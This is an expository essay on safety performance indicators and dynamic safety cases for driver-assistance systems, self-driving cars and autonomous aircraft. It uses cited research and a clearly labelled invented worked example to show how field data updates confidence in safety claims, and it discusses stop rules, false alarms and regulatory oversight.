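Some assumptions are about how often something happens, which developers cannot judge from a single vehicle. They can check these with safety performance indicators, which have long been used in aviation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, applies them to self-driving cars. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument.

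By this definition, a camera's 1% miss rate becomes an indicator only when the developer derives a threshold for it from the safety case, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the other sensors catch. How smoothly a car corners may matter to passengers, but it is a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. If one happens within the first 10 million, the claim may still be true, because the permitted rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one incident in that distance. A second incident within the same 10 million kilometres would be strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of two or more is only about 0.5%.

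Collisions are a lagging indicator because they show a problem after it has caused harm. A leading indicator, such as the number of pedestrians one sensor misses, can give earlier warning.

### A worked example

Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that a credible safety case for road tests with a human supervisor must include the claim that the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time. The same claim can be monitored in cars sold to the public. The following system and all its data are invented.

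A driver assistance system sounds a takeover warning when it reaches its limits. In the safety case, the developer claims that drivers respond to at least 95% of these warnings by steering or braking within two seconds. The monitoring metric is the share of late responses, calculated from steering and brake data, and the threshold is 5%. Before release, the developer tested 100 warnings in daylight, and drivers responded in time to 97.

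These results can serve as the prior, the starting estimate that new data will change. A beta distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, using the numbers of timely and late responses. New results are simply added to the old counts. In the first month, 50 cars give 400 warnings, and drivers respond in time to 372 and late to 28:

Before release: 97 / 100 = 97% timely

After one month: (97 + 372) / (100 + 400) = 93.8% timely

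More than 20 of the 400 responses were late, which breaches the indicator's threshold. The developer's confidence that drivers respond on time at least 95% of the time has fallen from 88% to about 13%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if drivers were still late only 3% of the time, as in the trial, more than 20 late responses would occur in about one month in 100.

Splitting the data by time of day shows where the problem is. The night row starts from an uninformative prior because the developer had not tested at night.

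| Data | Timely | Late | Estimated timely rate | Confidence that it is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before release | 97 | 3 | 97% | 88% |
| Trial and first month | 469 | 31 | 93.8% | 13% |
| Daytime, including trial | 388 | 12 | 97% | 98% |
| Night | 81 | 19 | 81% | Almost none |

The developer decided before release what it would do after a breach. It disables night use within a day, tells the regulator and marks the claim as open. Before restoring night use, it has to change the warning and test the new one at night on ordinary owners who are not expecting it. If 59 out of 59 owners responded in time, the result would support the 95% claim with 95% confidence. If a crash followed a late response, the developer would suspend the system everywhere until investigators had explained the crash.

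The calculation gives a warning in the trial the same weight as one on the road, which overstates the value of the trial evidence because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. It also treats the 400 responses as independent, although they come from only 50 cars. If two drivers gave most of the late responses at night, the developer would have a different problem to solve than if those responses were spread across many drivers.

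### Safety cases that change

An indicator is of little use if nobody revisits the safety case after approval. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed updating the argument throughout a system's life. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney described the safety case as an active document that should change as engineers learn more about the hazards and how well their precautions work.

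Denney and Pai show how measurements could change a risk estimate, using their example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Its safety case relies partly on a backup that takes over when the camera software fails. In 32 invented flight tests the backup worked 24 times, or 75%. Its operators then let the aircraft stray further before the backup acts, and it fails in four of the next ten taxi operations:

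(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

Together with the more frequent need for the backup, this raises the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. The official risk category does not change, because it covers a wide range of probabilities. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, 15 times the original and above the permitted level. Even then, the aircraft would leave the runway only about once in 4,200 operations, so counting accidents would reveal the danger slowly.

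The example also shows how hard it is to set a threshold. Denney and Pai allow at most two failures in ten operations. A backup that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of ten-operation samples and would fail four or more times in 22%. A breach in so small a sample is a good reason to collect more data, but weak evidence that the backup has got worse.

Researchers disagree about what a correction implies. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts its own view with the traditional one, that an argument that needs updating after release was invalid to begin with. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) maintains that the argument for a deployed vehicle should never be invalid, but accepts that breaches can reveal a need to update it before the risk becomes unreasonable. Developers can keep the argument both valid and open to updates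 by claiming less. In the invented example, the safety case could claim that the developer will detect slow responses within a month and act on them, and that the risk to the public during that month is tolerable.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose software that would automatically reopen a claim when confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 95%. At a 95% threshold, the invented driver claim would have been open from the start, because confidence in it was 88% at release. Their software can already rewrite parts of the argument when a mathematical analysis changes, but monitoring a running system is still a proposal, which they illustrate with an imagined robot that patrols a nuclear store.

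### What researchers have tested

Two methods from 2026 concern the perception software of automated cars. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, studied software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before release it had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. In a driving simulator, a monitor examined ten camera frames at a time and counted a frame as a violation if the software missed at least half the cones in it. With r good frames and s violations, it divides its opinion into three parts:

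belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Nine good frames and one violation give 75% belief, 8% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. The method adds this to the existing opinion about the detector, then applies an immediate penalty for the violation. The penalty is meant to keep a long good record from hiding a few recent failures, as it could in ordinary Bayesian updating.

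In the simulated drives, confidence fell after violations and recovered slowly, as the formula's designers intended, but they did not test whether a fall in confidence predicts a crash. The monitor's rules are also very lenient. A detector that missed four cones in every ten would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would rise. Frames without cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road would raise confidence in the detector. The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator supplied every cone's position, whereas a real car that fails to detect a cone usually has no record of the mistake.

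*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps separate estimates for different conditions, as in the day and night rows above. In 5,000 simulated cycles, their method recovered the failure rates they had built into eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. They then applied it to an object detector and a public collection of road images.

| Conditions | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
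|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The overall figure of 65% is precise, but it would badly mislead anyone planning to drive in fog at dawn. The images from those conditions contain only 22 people, so the true share detected could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%, all well below 65%. A developer could reasonably exclude such conditions from the operational design domain until it had more data. The method cannot be extended to every combination of conditions, because most would have almost no data. It also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so it would be slow to show that a detector was getting worse.

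None of this work shows that a dynamic safety case has prevented accidents in a fleet. Ruchkin's team and Herd and Heinemann used simulators, Denney and Pai used invented numbers, and the CUBICS images came from real roads but not from a car that relied on the method. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people, that practical applications "remain scarce". Counting incidents against a threshold is well established, at least in aviation, but using the counts to recalculate confidence in a safety argument is still largely a research idea.

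### What the monitors can miss

A monitor measures only what someone thought to measure. The invented indicator counts how quickly drivers respond to warnings, so it would record nothing if the car failed to detect a stopped lorry and gave no warning. The developer needs a separate indicator for missing warnings, perhaps based on how often drivers brake hard when the car hasn't warned them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge that their overall estimate leaves out situations nobody has encountered or imagined. Investigating every unexplained event can reveal some of these situations, but only if they leave a trace in the data.

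Monitors can also share the weaknesses of the system they check. Ruchkin and colleagues note that many advanced monitors depend on the same models of perception and movement that are in doubt. Tesla's system for detecting impaired cameras may have failed in this way in low sun. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for a British defence research laboratory, therefore give the monitor a separate argument with its own defeaters. They divide the monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Staff can also check the indicators themselves. In the invented example, they could watch a random sample of recordings each month to see whether the drivers counted as timely were looking at the road.

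That check matters because a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. Like the Autopilot drivers in the IIHS study, drivers in the invented fleet could learn to satisfy the system, by grabbing the wheel at each warning without looking up, and the indicator would then improve even though the danger hadn't changed.

Deaths are too rare to validate an indicator quickly. If 10,000 cars each drove 1,000 miles a month, the national death rate for 2025 would imply about one death every nine months. If the risk doubled, there would be one every four or five months, but reliably telling the two rates apart would take years. A developer could use more common events, for example by checking whether cars, roads or software versions with more late responses later have more crashes that set off an airbag. If they do not, the developer should stop using late responses as evidence of safety.

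### Limiting the risk of learning on the road

The strongest objection to provisional approval is that the public, including pedestrians who have not agreed to take part, bears the risk while the developer learns. Shadow mode avoids some of this risk by letting new software make decisions without controlling the car, so that engineers can compare them with what the driver did. This works for testing whether the software detects cones or pedestrians, but it cannot show how drivers behave when the software is in control, which is the evidence the invented safety case needs.

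Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, accept that nobody will know at release whether a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. They would allow release if the car is that safe as far as anyone can measure, the engineering is rigorous, the company learns from data in service, and its safety culture is open. These conditions are reasonable, but the last two require the public to trust the developer's future conduct, and the Uber and Boeing cases show why outsiders need to check it.

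A staged release limits how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose a system is ten times as deadly as human drivers, at 11 deaths per 100 million miles. If each car drives 1,000 miles a month, 50 cars would cause an expected 0.0055 deaths in the first month, and 100,000 cars would cause 11. The 50 cars were enough to expose the slow responses at night. But they would have only a 5% chance that month of encountering a fault that appears once in a million miles, so the fleet has to grow in stages, with new checks at each stage. Conservative limits on speed, weather and roads reduce the risk further, and the developer can relax them one at a time to tell which change caused a problem.

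Setting stop rules in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Denney and colleagues derive theirs from the safety target. If the updated risk has risen but is still below the target, the operator may improve the safeguards or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, the operator should stop. Accepting the risk needs a limit, because repeated small increases erode the safety margin.

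Such a rule could have grounded the 737 MAX once investigators linked MCAS to the Lion Air crash. Boeing and the FAA would have needed to agree beforehand that a fatal crash involving MCAS would suspend the system's "major" rating and, with it, the aircraft's permission to fly. Instead, the FAA relied on its untested assumption about how many crews would cope with an MCAS malfunction.

Stop rules also produce false alarms. If a developer tracks 50 independent indicators and each has a 1% probability of being breached by chance in a given month, at least one will be breached in about 40% of months. Suspending the whole fleet each time would be impractical, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations. Waiting is sensible when a trend is ambiguous but dangerous after a serious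 incident. A developer can instead match the response to the evidence, for example by lowering the maximum speed after one breach and suspending the system after a second breach or any serious injury.

Somebody outside the company must be able to check whether it followed its rules. Herd and Heinemann expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries and a record of how the company handled each breach. Summaries save time, but the company decides what goes into them. The gaps in the mileage data behind NHTSA's 40% figure for Autosteer became known only because an outside firm sued for the data. A regulator with access to the underlying records, including mileage, software versions and a random sample of recordings, could recalculate the indicators itself. It could also look for problems the company had never thought to measure.
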